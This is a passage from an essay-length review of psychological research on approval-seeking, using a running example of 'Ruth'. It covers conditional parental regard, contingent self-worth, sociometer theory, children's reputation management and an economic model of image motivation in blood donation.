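Children can also learn that a parent's love is conditional by watching how the parent treats others. Assor describes research in which students who thought their mother valued siblings or other people for high achievement were more likely to feel that her regard for them was conditional, and to have introjected reasons for studying. This complicates the comparison between Ruth and a sister whom their father loves just as warmly after a bad mark. If the sister sees how he treats Ruth, she may conclude that his love for her has conditions too. So if both sisters felt pressure, that would not show that the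 pressure was inborn.

### Conditional approval as ordinary upbringing

Most parents smile more at a child who shares than at one who hits, and several psychologists have defended this. In 1957 Robert Sears, Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin reported that withdrawing love helped children to internalize values such as consideration for others, though they suspected that it also harmed children emotionally. In 1968 Justin Aronfreed proposed a mechanism in which a parent's coldness makes a child anxious and the return of affection brings relief. In his account, the child eventually becomes anxious at the thought of misbehaving, even when the parent is away, and this anxiety discourages the misbehaviour. Jacob Gewirtz and Martha Pelaez-Nogueras later argued that conditional affection helps children to learn which behaviour adults want.

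Aronfreed's mechanism is close to introjection. In both accounts, the child carries the parent's condition as an unpleasant inner pressure, and the behaviour continues without the parent. They differ on whether good behaviour justifies the pressure, and whether parents could get the same behaviour with less of it.

The best evidence that conditional approval gets results comes from schools. Kanat-Maymon and colleagues surveyed 2,533 pupils in 107 Israeli classes about their homeroom teacher, who teaches them for several hours a week and looks after their welfare. Pupils rated how much the teacher's regard depended on their work, and how much they worked, paid attention and took part. On five-point scales, each extra point of conditional positive regard went with 0.24 points more engagement, and each extra point of conditional negative regard with 0.14 points less. Classes that reported more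 conditional positive regard on average were also more engaged.

Negative regard was associated with lower engagement only after the researchers held positive regard constant. Before that, it was unrelated to engagement (−.01). Pupils who reported one practice tended to report the other, so the two practices' opposite associations with engagement largely cancelled out. A pupil who rated the teacher a point higher on both would be expected to score only about 0.1 higher on engagement.

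Teachers may also warm to pupils who already work hard. And since the pupils described lessons with that same teacher, the study doesn't show whether they would keep working hard once the teacher's regard no longer depended on their effort.

Assor replies to defenders of conditional regard that it differs from praise. A child can hear plenty of praise without concluding that her parents' love, or her worth, depends on earning it. The distinction is reasonable, but the questionnaires may not capture it. A pupil who agrees that her teacher appreciates her "much more than usual" when she studies hard could be describing ordinary encouragement. If many pupils mean this, the scale for positive regard mixes conditional regard, which is harmful according to the theory, with encouragement, which is not. That might help explain the scale's weak link with depression.

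Defenders of conditional regard could also say that inner pressure is a stage on the way to accepting a value, so the harm is temporary. Assor and colleagues answer that their students showed no sign of having moved past this stage. Those who recalled more conditional regard felt no greater sense of choice than the others, and sometimes felt less. This counts against the argument, but a proper test would follow the same children as they grew up.

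Self-determination theorists' main reply is that parents do better to make clear that they are disappointed by what a child did but still love the child, explain why it matters, and ask what went wrong. Whether this works depends on which behaviour the parents want. In the second study by Roth and colleagues, the questions about emotions described a parent who thought the child should hide anger or fear. Autonomy support in these disagreements was almost unrelated to hiding the feelings (−.10 to .11) but positively related to trying to understand them (.18 to .34). Self-determination theorists consider this the healthier result, but a parent who wanted a son to stop showing fear might disagree.

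The theory predicts that conditional regard will produce pressure even in communities where parents put more weight on obedience. Assor reports that the link between conditional regard and introjection also appears among Bedouins in Israel, whose culture values deference to parents, but gives no figures. The pooled data include a dissertation by Kollat (2007) in which conditional regard correlated with contingent self-worth at .46 among Black women, .12 among Black men, .24 among White women and .34 among White men. These differences are hard to interpret because each group had only 52 to 89 people.

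Cultures may also differ in which form of conditional regard parents use. In 2008 Qin and colleagues reported that Chinese children described parents who reacted harshly to failure but not warmly to success. Negative regard without positive regard, which was rare among the German pupils, might be common in such families. If Roth and colleagues are right about how the two forms work, children in these families should show more resentment and less introjection than those in the German and Israeli samples.

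## Self-worth that depends on approval

Inner pressure might keep Ruth studying after her father has stopped caring about marks, but it doesn't explain why she minds what a tutor or a stranger thinks of her. Research on contingent self-worth suggests that she judges her own worth by other people's opinions of her. If a colleague forgets to ask her to lunch, she takes it as a judgment of her worth.

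Psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe set out this account in 2001. In *Seeking Self-Esteem*, Crocker and Park (2003) explain that changes in self-esteem act as internal rewards and punishments, because a rise feels good and a fall hurts. This could explain how approval keeps its value under the simple learning rule described earlier. If Ruth's self-esteem rises whenever someone approves of her, approval still leads to something good even when the other person does nothing more for her, so λ never falls to 0.

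The lift in self-esteem from approval is brief. Crocker (2002) argues in *The Costs of Seeking Self-Esteem* that people need ever greater success or reassurance to feel it again. They may also mistake silence for disapproval.

### Level, stability and contingency

The level of a person's self-esteem is how highly she usually rates herself. Its stability is how little that rating changes from day to day, and its contingency is what the changes depend on. Suppose two women rate themselves out of 7 on five days. One answers 5 every time, while the other answers 7, 3, 6, 4 and 5. Both average 5, so the level is the same, but the second woman's self-esteem is less stable. It is probably contingent on approval if her good days are the ones when people praise her, but probably not if they are the ones when she has slept well.

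A person's dependence on approval can stay hidden for years. An actor surrounded by admirers may have high, steady self-esteem that would collapse after his first bad reviews. Someone who depends on approval but rarely receives it may have low self-esteem most of the time. Crocker and Park report that among first-year students on a mostly white American campus, basing self-esteem on others' approval was more strongly associated with lower self-esteem for Black students than for white students. They suggest that prejudice and the majority's standards made approval harder for Black students to get.

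Deci and Ryan contrast contingent self-esteem with "true" self-esteem, which doesn't depend on meeting any standard. In their view, it develops when people act effectively and by their own choice, among others who accept them unconditionally. Because failure doesn't threaten it, people don't have to defend it. Crocker suspects that few people have it, at least in North America. Only 4% of the first-year students she surveyed scored low on all seven contingencies she measured, and even they may have based their self-worth on something she didn't ask about.

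Ego involvement is the temporary form of contingent self-worth, in which people feel that their worth depends on how they do at a particular task. Experimenters can produce it by telling people that a puzzle measures their intelligence. Deci and his collaborators treat ego involvement as an example of introjection.

### Asking people what their self-worth depends on

The standard questionnaire, the Contingencies of Self-Worth Scale, covers seven domains: others' approval, appearance, outdoing others in competition, academic competence, family support, virtue and God's love. Each has five statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The approval statements include "My self-esteem depends on the opinions others hold of me" and "I can't respect myself if others don't respect me". The other three, such as "I don't care what other people think of me", are scored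 in reverse. In *Contingencies of self-worth in college students* (2003), answers from 1,418 students fitted a model with seven separate domains better than several alternatives.

Two of the five approval statements don't mention self-worth. A woman who cares about her boss's opinion only because she wants a promotion would disagree with a statement that she doesn't care what others think. She could score 7 on those two statements and 1 on the other three, averaging 3.4 without basing any self-worth on approval. Someone indifferent to other people's opinions would average 1.

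The distinction between domains helps separate the Ruth who has kept her father's standard from the Ruth who wants approval. In one study that Crocker and Park describe, people imagined that they returned a lost wallet with the cash still in it and the owner berated them. People who based their self-worth more on virtue expected to feel more virtuous, while those who based it more on approval expected to feel less approved of. Those who relied more on approval than on virtue also expected a larger drop in self-esteem.

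### What happens when the verdict arrives

People may not react to events as they imagine they would, so Crocker and two colleagues followed 32 students applying to graduate school. From mid-February to mid-April, the students rated their self-esteem online twice a week and on any day they heard from a programme. The more they based their self-worth on academic competence, the more their self-esteem rose after an acceptance and fell after a rejection, compared with days without news. Among the students whose self-worth depended most on academic competence, rejections lowered self-esteem much more than acceptances raised it, according to Crocker and Park (2011). Students whose self-worth depended little on it were still pleased or disappointed by the news, but their opinion of themselves didn't change.

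Larger swings in self-esteem also predicted more depressive symptoms in April, after the researchers adjusted for symptoms at the start. The standardised coefficient (β) was .28, so a student whose self-esteem was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more variable would be expected to have symptoms 0.28 standard deviations higher. With so few students, the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

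A later study of 122 psychology and engineering students found that ordinary bad grades also lowered self-esteem more in students who based it on academic success, especially women in engineering. However, both studies tested academic success, which is at most a specialised kind of approval.

In Park and Crocker's (2007) *Contingencies of Self-worth and Responses to Negative Interpersonal Feedback*, 90 students met in same-sex pairs, chatted about their weekends and then rated each other in separate rooms. One student in each pair saw ratings that were supposedly from the partner but that the experimenter had filled in. The ratings were lukewarm, with 4 out of 7 for being likable, friendly, warm and outgoing, 3 for being interesting and charismatic, and 2 for poise. The other student saw no ratings.

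Among students who saw the sheet, basing self-worth on approval predicted lower self-esteem immediately afterwards (β = −.35). Among those who saw nothing, the relationship was slightly positive (.23) and could have been due to chance. The students' usual level of self-esteem did not change how they reacted to the ratings. These results support the mechanism quite well, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the unfavorable ratings, and the partner's opinion had little practical importance.

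The result is less certain for approval specifically. When Park and Crocker removed the overlap between approval and the other six contingencies, the coefficient for self-esteem shrank to −.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for bad mood fell from .47 to .32 but remained significant. Students who based their self-worth on family support also had lower self-esteem after the ratings.

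Mark Leary and colleagues reported in 2003 that rejection lowered self-esteem even in people who said that others' opinions didn't affect them. If that is right, these people are mistaken about themselves. Park and Crocker point out that Leary's participants heard from a group or over a speakerphone, whereas participants in their own study had just met the person who seemed to have judged them. They accept that a harsher rejection might hurt everyone.

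### The costs of needing a good verdict

Crocker and Park (2004), in *The Costly Pursuit of Self-Esteem*, argue that trying to prove one's worth brings short-term pleasure but often harms learning, relationships and health. In one experiment, students took a graduate admissions test, which some of them failed, and then listened to another student's personal problem. According to Ohio State University's page on the *Contingencies of Self-Worth (CSW) Scale*, a questionnaire, listeners who had failed, had high self-esteem and based it on academic success came across as more preoccupied and less likeable, apparently because they were worried about having failed.

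The largest test of these costs followed 642 students through their first year at university. They completed the contingencies questionnaire the summer before they arrived and reported their problems the following April. Those who based their self-worth on academic success spent more time studying (β = .15) but also had more academic problems, such as time pressure (.15). Basing self-worth on appearance predicted social and academic problems, aggression, drinking and drug use, and disordered eating. When Crocker controlled for personality, level of self-esteem and club memberships, most of the effects of appearance disappeared, but the effect on disordered eating remained (.25).

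Students who based their self-worth on approval were less aggressive (−.26), and controlling for personality barely changed this (−.27). People who need to be liked may avoid picking fights. This benefit was the only outcome that basing self-worth on approval predicted. Crocker concludes that external contingencies, those that require validation from others, do a lot of harm, but her evidence comes mainly from self-worth based on appearance, competition and academic success.

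A recent German study links contingent self-worth to childhood experience and overwork. Brueckmann, Wild and Wolff (2025), in *Planting the seed*, surveyed 624 university students, most of them women studying psychology or teaching. The students recalled how much a parent had withdrawn affection over bad marks at school. They also reported how much their self-esteem now depended on academic success, whether they neglected leisure and exercise to study, and how burned out they felt.

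| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Remembered withdrawal of affection and contingent self-esteem | .23 |
| Contingent self-esteem and excessive study | .56 |
| Excessive study and exhaustion | .54 |
| Remembered withdrawal of affection and exhaustion | .13 |

These results fit a sequence in which a parent's coldness makes self-esteem depend on marks, the student overworks to protect it, and exhaustion follows. But the students recalled their childhoods in the same survey that measured everything else, so exhaustion may have coloured their memories. Even if those memories are accurate, remembered parental withdrawal shares less than 2% of its variance with exhaustion, and the path through self-esteem and overwork accounts for only about half of that association (.06 of .13). Only 334 students answered the questions about excessive study, so the researchers had to estimate its relationships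 with the other measures for the full sample.

The link with overwork also fits poorly with the idea that withdrawing affection makes children give up. Brueckmann and colleagues didn't ask about extra affection for good marks, which often accompanies withdrawal for bad ones and may cause some of the overwork.

### One trait or several

Deci and Ryan focus on whether a person's self-esteem is contingent, while Crocker focuses on what it is contingent on. The graduate-school study supports Crocker's emphasis, because only the academic score predicted how students reacted to both acceptances and rejections. The first-year study also supports it, because basing self-worth on academic success predicted hours of study, while basing it on appearance predicted hours of grooming and exercise.

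But the domains overlap. Liu and Huang (2018), in *Contingencies of Self-Worth on Positive and Negative Events*, gave 393 Taiwanese undergraduates the seven-domain questionnaire and a general measure of contingent self-esteem. The general measure correlated at .61 with approval, .61 to .68 with appearance, competition and academic success, but only about .24 with virtue and God's love. People who depend on one kind of outside validation therefore tend to depend on others, which may be why the effect of approval weakened when Park and Crocker removed the overlap.

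Liu and Huang also found that how much students' self-esteem rose with approval was only weakly related to how much it fell with disapproval (*r* = .20). Students with larger falls tended to have more depressive symptoms (*r* = .33), while those with larger rises tended to have slightly fewer (*r* = −.13). The original approval subscale can't show this difference because it has no statements specifically about rises.

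### Low self-esteem under another name?

People who base their self-worth on approval tend to have lower self-esteem, but the correlation is modest, at −.28 in Park and Crocker's experiment and −.36 on the original subscale in Taiwan, or 8% and 13% shared variance. The two measures are clearly different, but contingency may still predict nothing beyond what self-esteem predicts. In the Taiwanese data, the approval score was unrelated to depression once the researchers controlled for self-esteem, even when they separated gains from losses. Contingency may do no harm of its own, or repeated disapproval may gradually lower the self-esteem of people who depend on approval, in which case controlling for self-esteem would hide the harm.

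Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, is another possible explanation. In *Level of Self-Esteem and Contingencies of Self-Worth*, Crocker and Luhtanen (2003) found that, among 631 of the first-year students, academic contingency still predicted academic and financial problems after controlling for neuroticism and other traits. Low self-esteem predicted social problems instead. So academic contingency is more than neuroticism or low self-esteem. For approval, the best evidence of a separate effect is still the experiment with the lukewarm ratings, which accounted for self-esteem but didn't measure neuroticism.

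Contingent self-worth isn't quite the same as introjection. Among 641 Belgian pupils, van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues found that contingent academic self-esteem correlated at .41 with introjected reasons for studying, but nearly as strongly with valuing the work (.39) and enjoying it (.35).

### Approval as a means to feeling worthy

If Ruth wants approval because it makes her feel worthy, her motive may be self-sustaining, but she doesn't want approval for its own sake. The same would be true if she wanted it to relieve guilt. Feeling worthy may also be a means to something else, since Crocker and Park suspect that people base their self-worth on whatever they have come to believe will keep them safe and accepted.

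A need to feel worthy doesn't always make people persist. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues gave 72 students puzzles that supposedly tested their competence, arranged for half of them to do badly, and then left each student alone with extra puzzles and a magazine. Students whose self-esteem was more contingent had felt tenser during the test and spent less time on the extra puzzles, whether they had done well or badly. Those who had failed could have tried to redeem themselves, but perhaps they feared failing again or saw nothing to gain once the test was over.

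People may also see approval as more than a means to worth. Ruth might take her tutor's praise as evidence that she is capable, because she thinks the tutor is a good judge. Or she might believe that being worthwhile just means being well thought of by others. Approval would then be part of the worth she wants for its own sake, as good food is part of a good holiday and not just a way of getting one. A statement like "I can't respect myself if others don't respect me" fits either belief.

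Undeserved praise could help show whether approval raises a person's self-esteem because they take it as evidence of their ability or for some other reason. Suppose Ruth's colleagues admire her for a report that she knows somebody else wrote. Their admiration is no evidence of her ability, so if it still raises her self-esteem, there must be another reason. She may believe that being admired is what gives a person worth, or her self-esteem may rise whenever people accept her, as Leary's sociometer theory would predict.

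## The view that concern for others' regard is inborn

If Ruth's self-esteem rises whenever people accept her, whether or not she deserves it, she may never have had to learn to want their acceptance. Allport and Skinner assumed that a child first wants things like food and comfort, and comes to want approval because of them. Self-determination theory already includes an inborn need for closeness. In the third view, people are also born disposed to care how others regard them, so upbringing can shape this concern but doesn't create it.

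### Why a direct concern might have evolved

Human children depend on others for many years, and adults have rarely done well alone either. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) list shared food, mates, help with raising children, and protection from predators as benefits of belonging to a group. A person competing alone against a group for food will usually lose. Children who resisted being left alone would have received more care, and more of them would have survived to have children of their own.

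On this argument, an inborn dislike of being disliked would have protected our ancestors better than a desire only for food and safety, which would have left them to learn from experience that other people's goodwill provided both. The penalty for annoying the neighbours might not come until the next famine, and someone who learned the value of acceptance by losing it might die as a result. Approval would therefore be a means to survival only in evolutionary terms, while the individual would want it directly, just as people enjoy sugar without thinking about calories.

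*The emergence of emotionally modern humans* adds a reason to expect concern for others' regard to be stronger in humans than in other apes. Early human mothers relied on other adults to help feed and look after their young, so infants had to appeal to people who had less reason than their mothers to care for them. Infants who sought attention, and felt some pride at approval and shame at disapproval, would have received more help. This would explain why humans want approval and not just company, but nobody can check what those infants felt.

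### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary propose that people have an inborn drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, caring relationships. Satisfying this drive requires both frequent, pleasant contact with a few people and stable bonds in which each person cares about the other's welfare. Friendly chats with a series of strangers wouldn't be enough, nor would having a devoted friend they never saw.

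They set nine requirements for calling a motive fundamental. It should operate in nearly all conditions, affect people's emotions, direct their thinking, cause lasting harm when frustrated, and prompt efforts to satisfy it, which subside once they succeed. It should also be universal, not derive from other motives, influence many kinds of behaviour, and help explain matters outside psychology, such as history and economics. They add that their theory would be wrong if, for example, many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

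The requirement that the motive not derive from other motives separates them from Allport and Skinner, and they concede that it is hard to show that a motive meets it. Their main argument is that a motive that operates almost everywhere, without special circumstances, probably doesn't depend on another one. This argument is weak for approval, because approval accompanies food and comfort in almost every childhood, so a learned wish for it would also turn up almost everywhere.

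Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, still hold that the need to belong probably evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. But belonging differs from approval. Baumeister and Leary link the need for approval to the need to belong because people must win approval to form and keep relationships. If that is the only connection, people want approval only as a means to belonging, which they want for its own sake.

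The theory also doesn't fit Ruth well. Once someone has enough good relationships, the drive to form more should weaken. If Ruth has close friends as well as a kind father, her need to belong should be mostly satisfied, and an 85 shouldn't spoil her weekend.

### What Harlow's monkeys wanted

In the 1950s many behaviourists and psychoanalysts thought infants became attached to their mothers because their mothers fed them. Harry Harlow tested this by separating eight newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each two artificial mothers, a bare wire frame and a frame covered in soft cloth. Four of the monkeys could get milk only from the wire mother, and the other four only from the cloth mother.

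Both groups of infant monkeys spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. Those that fed from the wire mother went to it to drink and then left. Harlow reported in 1958 that these monkeys lost interest in the wire mother as they aged and grew more interested in the cloth one, the opposite of what should have happened if feeding had created the attachment. When he frightened infants with a moving toy, they ran to the cloth mother.

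These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attachment is a by-product of feeding. They provide less evidence about approval, because a cloth-covered frame can't approve of a monkey and feels the same however the monkey behaves. Harlow's experiment supports an inborn wish for comforting contact, but approval might still get its value by signalling that such contact will follow.

### Self-esteem as a gauge

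If exclusion was dangerous for early humans, they would have benefited from some way of noticing that it was coming. Leary's sociometer theory holds that self-esteem serves this purpose. According to the theory, people continually pick up cues about how much others value their relationship with them, and are especially alert to any decline. A sign of decline lowers self-esteem, and the unpleasant feeling draws attention to the problem and prompts an attempt to fix it. A person's usual level of self-esteem is their general sense of being someone whom others value.

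This reverses the explanation in which Ruth wants approval because it makes her feel worthy. According to Leary, people who seem to be protecting their self-esteem are usually trying to stay acceptable to others, just as a driver fills the tank to keep the car running, not to move the needle on the fuel gauge. The theory also conflicts with Deci and Ryan's ideal of a "true" self-esteem that needs no outside support, because for Leary, self-esteem that didn't respond to other people's reactions would be malfunctioning.

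The theory explains why public failures hurt self-esteem more than private ones, and why people tend to base their self-esteem on qualities that others value, such as competence, likability and looks. Both facts also fit the view that people learned in childhood what acceptance brings, so they are stronger evidence against the idea that self-esteem is a purely private judgment than for the idea that concern for others' regard is inborn.

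In *Calibrating the sociometer*, Leary and colleagues described four studies in which people imagined or received another person's evaluation. As evaluations became more favorable, people's feelings about themselves improved along an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a change from mild dislike to mild liking made more difference than a change from liking to adoration. This pattern fits a gauge for detecting rejection, since someone whom others already like is in little danger of it. People with low self-esteem felt worse overall, but evaluations affected their feelings no more than anyone else's.

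### People who say they don't care

If the sociometer is part of human nature, others' opinions should affect how people feel about themselves, even the many people who insist they are unaffected. Leary, Gallagher and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The invalidity of disclaimers about the effects of social feedback on self-esteem*, using two experiments that compared people who claimed to be unaffected with people who said that others' evaluations did affect their self-esteem.

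In a study described in Wake Forest University's *Who cares what others think?*, college students completed a measure of self-esteem and questionnaires about themselves. They then received feedback on whether other members of their group, having seen their answers, wanted to get to know them. The researchers then measured how the students felt about themselves. Approval and disapproval affected both groups equally.

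Someone who says "I don't care what people think" may mean only that she doesn't change her plans to please them. In the second experiment, Leary avoided this ambiguity by describing to the students, weeks in advance, the exact situation they would face and asking how it would affect their self-esteem. Those who predicted that it wouldn't affect them still reacted as much as the others, so they were wrong about their own reactions to a specific situation. Leary suspects that Americans grow up believing they ought to ignore other people's opinions, which makes it harder to admit, even to themselves, that they don't.

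This matters because the usual way to find out who needs approval is to ask people. But the experiments measured self-esteem soon after the feedback. A student might feel hurt briefly, forget it within hours, and never try to win over the people who rejected her. She would then be right that she doesn't need approval, even if she was wrong that disapproval doesn't affect her.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the experiment using lukewarm ratings, in which students who based their self-worth on approval did react more, perhaps because the rejection was milder. None of these experiments included newborns, however, so even a reaction shared by every American student could have been learned.

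### When children start to care who is watching

Evidence from young children should help show whether this concern is inborn, since they have had less time to learn it. Embarrassment is one early sign of it. According to *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, infants in Western countries typically begin between 18 and 24 months to show embarrassment when they see themselves in a mirror or become the centre of attention. They smile and look away, sometimes touching their face. Researchers link this to self-awareness, because children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about the same age.

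Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat tested whether toddlers also change their behavior when someone is watching. Their research, reported in Neuroscience News' *Toddlers Care What Others Think*, involved 144 children aged 14 to 24 months and a remote-controlled robot. In one experiment, an adult demonstrated two remotes, responding happily to one ("Wow! Isn't that great?") and unhappily to the other ("Uh-oh!"). She then either watched the child play or turned away to read a magazine. Children used the first remote more often when she was watching and the second more often when she wasn't. When she had responded neutrally to both, whether she watched didn't affect which one they chose.

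By about five, children also treat others differently when they are being watched. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 five-year-olds a sheet to fill with stickers. Half were one sticker short and could complete the sheet only by stealing from a child who would supposedly play later. The other half had a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for that child. Some children were alone, while an unfamiliar child from their day-care centre watched the others. The researchers also tested 14 chimpanzees, which could pull a rope to deprive another chimpanzee of food or to give it some, with or without a dominant male watching.

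| Behaviour | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees helped | 34% | 36% |

The difference in children's stealing was statistically significant, but the difference in helping was not, even on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach. Engelmann and colleagues chose a child as the observer to make fear of punishment less likely, although a child could still tell a teacher.

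The comparison with chimpanzees is less direct than it looks. A chimpanzee that "stole" couldn't eat the food, because pulling the rope put it out of everyone's reach. The researchers also suggest that chimpanzees may be unable to work out what an observer thinks of them, in which case their behaviour shows little about whether they would care. Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023) describe another comparison, without the food problem, in which chimpanzees were more motivated to get resources when they had to compete for them, but only the children tried harder just because somebody was watching.

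Children's generosity also depends on what the observer can see. Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues (2012), in *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions*, let 32 five-year-olds decide whether a classmate got one sticker or four. The deciding child received the same number either way. When the classmate could see both the child and the stickers on offer, children chose the generous option 67% of the time. This fell to 30% with either opaque sticker containers or a screen between the children, and to 14% with both.

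Random choices would have been generous 50% of the time, so children who could hide what they were doing were actively stingy, even though they would have lost nothing by being generous. Leimgruber and colleagues think calling the task a game may have made the children competitive. The classmates would also see each other again, so the generous children may have wanted to avoid an argument later. In that case, they would again have been seeking approval as a means to an end.

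Later experiments have mostly found the same effect of an audience. *Concern for Group Reputation Increases Prosociality in Young Children* found that five-year-olds shared more with fictitious children when their donations were public, including when only their group's total would be known. Rapp (2019) found that 144 four- and five-year-olds shared more when donors might be shown publicly. In *If she watches, I will share*, a preregistered experiment with 161 children aged five to eight, Christner, Sticker and colleagues found that children shared more when another person observed them but not when they observed themselves. This suggests that they shared more because of the audience and not simply because they were thinking about themselves.

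Pictures of eyes have a less reliable effect. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds gave more after seeing them. But in *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* (Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues, 2015), a study of 42 five-year-olds in Japan, children gave no more than usual when a screen displayed staring eyes. They did give more when the experimenter, who could respond to what they did, was watching.

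Children sometimes protect a reputation even when nobody is watching. In three experiments with 361 preschoolers, an adult told some of the children that classmates had spoken well of them, then left each child alone with a guessing game that was easy to cheat at. By age five, children who had been told this cheated less than those who had been told nothing. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, however, hearing that they had a reputation for being smart made children aged three to five less honest in such a game. The children seem to have been living up to the particular reputation they had, whether or not that required honesty.

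Other people's regard doesn't explain all of children's negative emotions, though. In *Young children show negative emotions after failing to help others*, children who failed to help someone looked equally unhappy whether or not anyone was watching. They may have felt sorry for the other person or fallen short of a standard of their own.

Most of this evidence comes from cities in wealthy countries. One exception is an experiment with 125 children aged three to eight from a German city and two rural populations in Namibia, the Hai||om and the Ovambo. An adult demonstrated a task using unnecessary steps, and children in all three populations copied more of these steps if the adult stayed. In the same populations, 240 children showed more positive emotion when working with another child than when working alone, but the size of the difference varied. The copying result is closer to a concern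 with being watched, although children might also copy an adult who is present because they think the game requires it.

### Early appearance and fast learning

A two-year-old has already seen thousands of smiles followed by cuddles, food and play. Under the simple learning rule described earlier, ten such pairings give approval nearly nine-tenths of its full value. Caring about approval at 24 months is therefore no evidence against learning. The toddlers in the robot study learned within minutes which remote the adult disliked, and may have expected her to scold them for using it.

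A late start wouldn't show that the concern is learned, either, since puberty is inborn and takes more than a decade to arrive. Shen, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation Management and Psychological Mechanisms in Children's Prosocial Behavior*, conclude that acting well to win a reputation isn't innate, because younger children help for other reasons. Two-year-olds respond just as positively when somebody else helps a person in need as when they do the helping, while five-year-olds are happier if they are the one who helps, particularly with others present. But acting well is only one way to seek approval, and a child might care about approval from the start and take years to discover that helping earns it.

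Children become more calculating about others' regard as they get older. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight-year-olds shared more when an observer might later choose them as a partner than when the observer only watched. Children who wanted only to be well thought of would have had less reason to treat the two observers differently.

The chimpanzees provide better evidence than the children's ages do. They live in groups and have many chances to learn that displeasing a dominant male has consequences, yet his presence didn't change their behaviour. Something about humans makes them readier to respond to an audience. The difference could be a stronger wish for approval, or a better understanding of what others are thinking combined with ordinary wishes. Experiments that only compare children with and without an audience can't distinguish between these explanations.

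### An inborn concern that experience adjusts

Even if everyone is born with some concern for others' regard, this doesn't explain why Ruth needs approval more than her sister does. Botto observes that some people care so much about their image that they suffer from social anxiety, while others care too little to cooperate well. Baumeister and Leary expect the need to belong to be stronger in some people than in others. Some of this variation may be genetic, which researchers can examine with twin studies, but experience could also adjust a system that everyone has.

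A simple equation shows where experience might act. Let *a* be how accepted a person feels at a given moment, from −1 (rejected) to 1 (fully accepted), and let *E* be her self-esteem at that moment on a seven-point scale:

*E* = *b* + *ka*

Here *b* is her usual level and *k* is how strongly acceptance affects her. A straight line is only an approximation because the curve is S-shaped. Suppose both sisters have a *b* of 5, but *k* is 2 for Ruth and 0.5 for her sister. After a cool remark that both experience as −0.5, Ruth drops to 4 and her sister only to 4.75.

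The inborn view requires *k* to be above zero in nearly everyone. Leary's 2003 experiments support this and suggest that people are poor judges of their own *k*. *Calibrating the sociometer* suggests that *b* and *k* are largely separate, since people with low self-esteem were no more reactive than others. The experiment with lukewarm ratings suggests that *k* is higher in people who base their self-worth on approval. The sisters might also differ in *a*. If their father was often cold without explanation, Ruth may have learned to read a colleague's silence as rejection, while her sister assumes the colleague is busy.

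On this combined view, Allport was asking the wrong question about approval, because approval didn't have to change from a means into an end. Upbringing taught Ruth what earns approval and how easily she can lose it, and may have made her more sensitive to losing it. Baumeister and Leary's theory is compatible with this view. They suggest that evolution made social contact pleasant and its absence painful, and that these feelings guide what people learn.

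The combined view can accommodate almost any result unless its defenders say in advance whether an experience will raise or lower a person's sensitivity to approval. Conditional love might make a child more sensitive because so much depends on approval, or less sensitive because caring hurts too much. Baumeister and Leary predict that people who lack belonging will try harder to get it, but Park and Crocker cite experiments in which rejection led to numbness and emotional withdrawal instead of distress.

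Defenders also need to say when sensitivity to others' regard stops adjusting. If it adjusted throughout life, Ruth's should have fallen during the years when her father was kind to her whatever she did. Her ruined weekend makes sense only if childhood has a lasting effect on her sensitivity, or if she avoids disapproval so carefully that she never finds out how little it would hurt her.

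## The view that approval is still sought for what it brings

A simpler explanation of Ruth's behaviour is that she still has good reasons to care what people think of her. Her manager decides who gets promoted, doctors are more likely to follow her advice if they think she is competent, and friends do more for people they like. On this view, adults seek approval because a good reputation brings them jobs, partners and help.

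On this view, even seeking strangers' approval can make sense. Suppose making a good impression on someone new at work takes Ruth 1 unit of effort, and one in fifty of these people later does her a favour worth 100 units because of it. Impressing everyone then brings her an average of 2 units per person, twice the effort it takes. Someone who saw her only with the other forty-nine might conclude that she wanted approval for its own sake.

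She might also apply the same policy where it can't benefit her, such as with a fellow passenger on a train abroad. The strict version of this view predicts that people stop caring about others' opinions once they know they can't benefit from them. In a looser version, people follow a rule of thumb that usually benefits them, and sometimes apply it too widely.

### How payment can spoil a good deed

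Economists have studied image motivation, the wish for others to see one as good or able, mostly through generosity. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled how someone decides whether to do a good deed when others will draw conclusions from the choice. For a yes-or-no decision such as giving blood, a simplified version of the net payoff from giving is

*v* + *my* − *c* + *w*(*G* − *N*)

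Here *v* is how much the person values the deed in itself, *y* is any payment, *m* is how much she values money, and *c* is the time and discomfort the deed involves. Observers can't see *v*, so they estimate it from what she does. *G* is the average *v* they expect among people who give, and *N* is the average they expect among people who don't. The weight *w* is how much their opinion matters to her, and it grows as more people hear about her choice. The full model also subtracts a penalty for seeming greedy.

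Suppose Ruth's hospital asks 100 staff to give blood. Thirty of them care about donating (*v* = 10) and seventy don't (*v* = 0). The cost is 13 for everyone, and *w* is 0.5. Without payment, only the thirty give, so *G* is 10, *N* is 0, and the improvement in a donor's image is worth 5 to her. Her net payoff is 10 − 13 + 5 = 2. If nobody knew who had donated, her payoff would be −3 and she wouldn't give.

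The hospital then offers a payment that twenty-five of the indifferent staff value at 20 and nobody else values at all. Those twenty-five start donating. If the original thirty kept donating too, only 30 of the 55 donors would care about donating, so *G* would fall to about 5.5 and the image benefit to about 2.7. That no longer makes up for the shortfall of 3, so the original donors stop. Donations fall from 30 to 25, and observers now think worse of donors than of everyone else. The paid donors still gain, because the money is worth more to them than the damage to their image.

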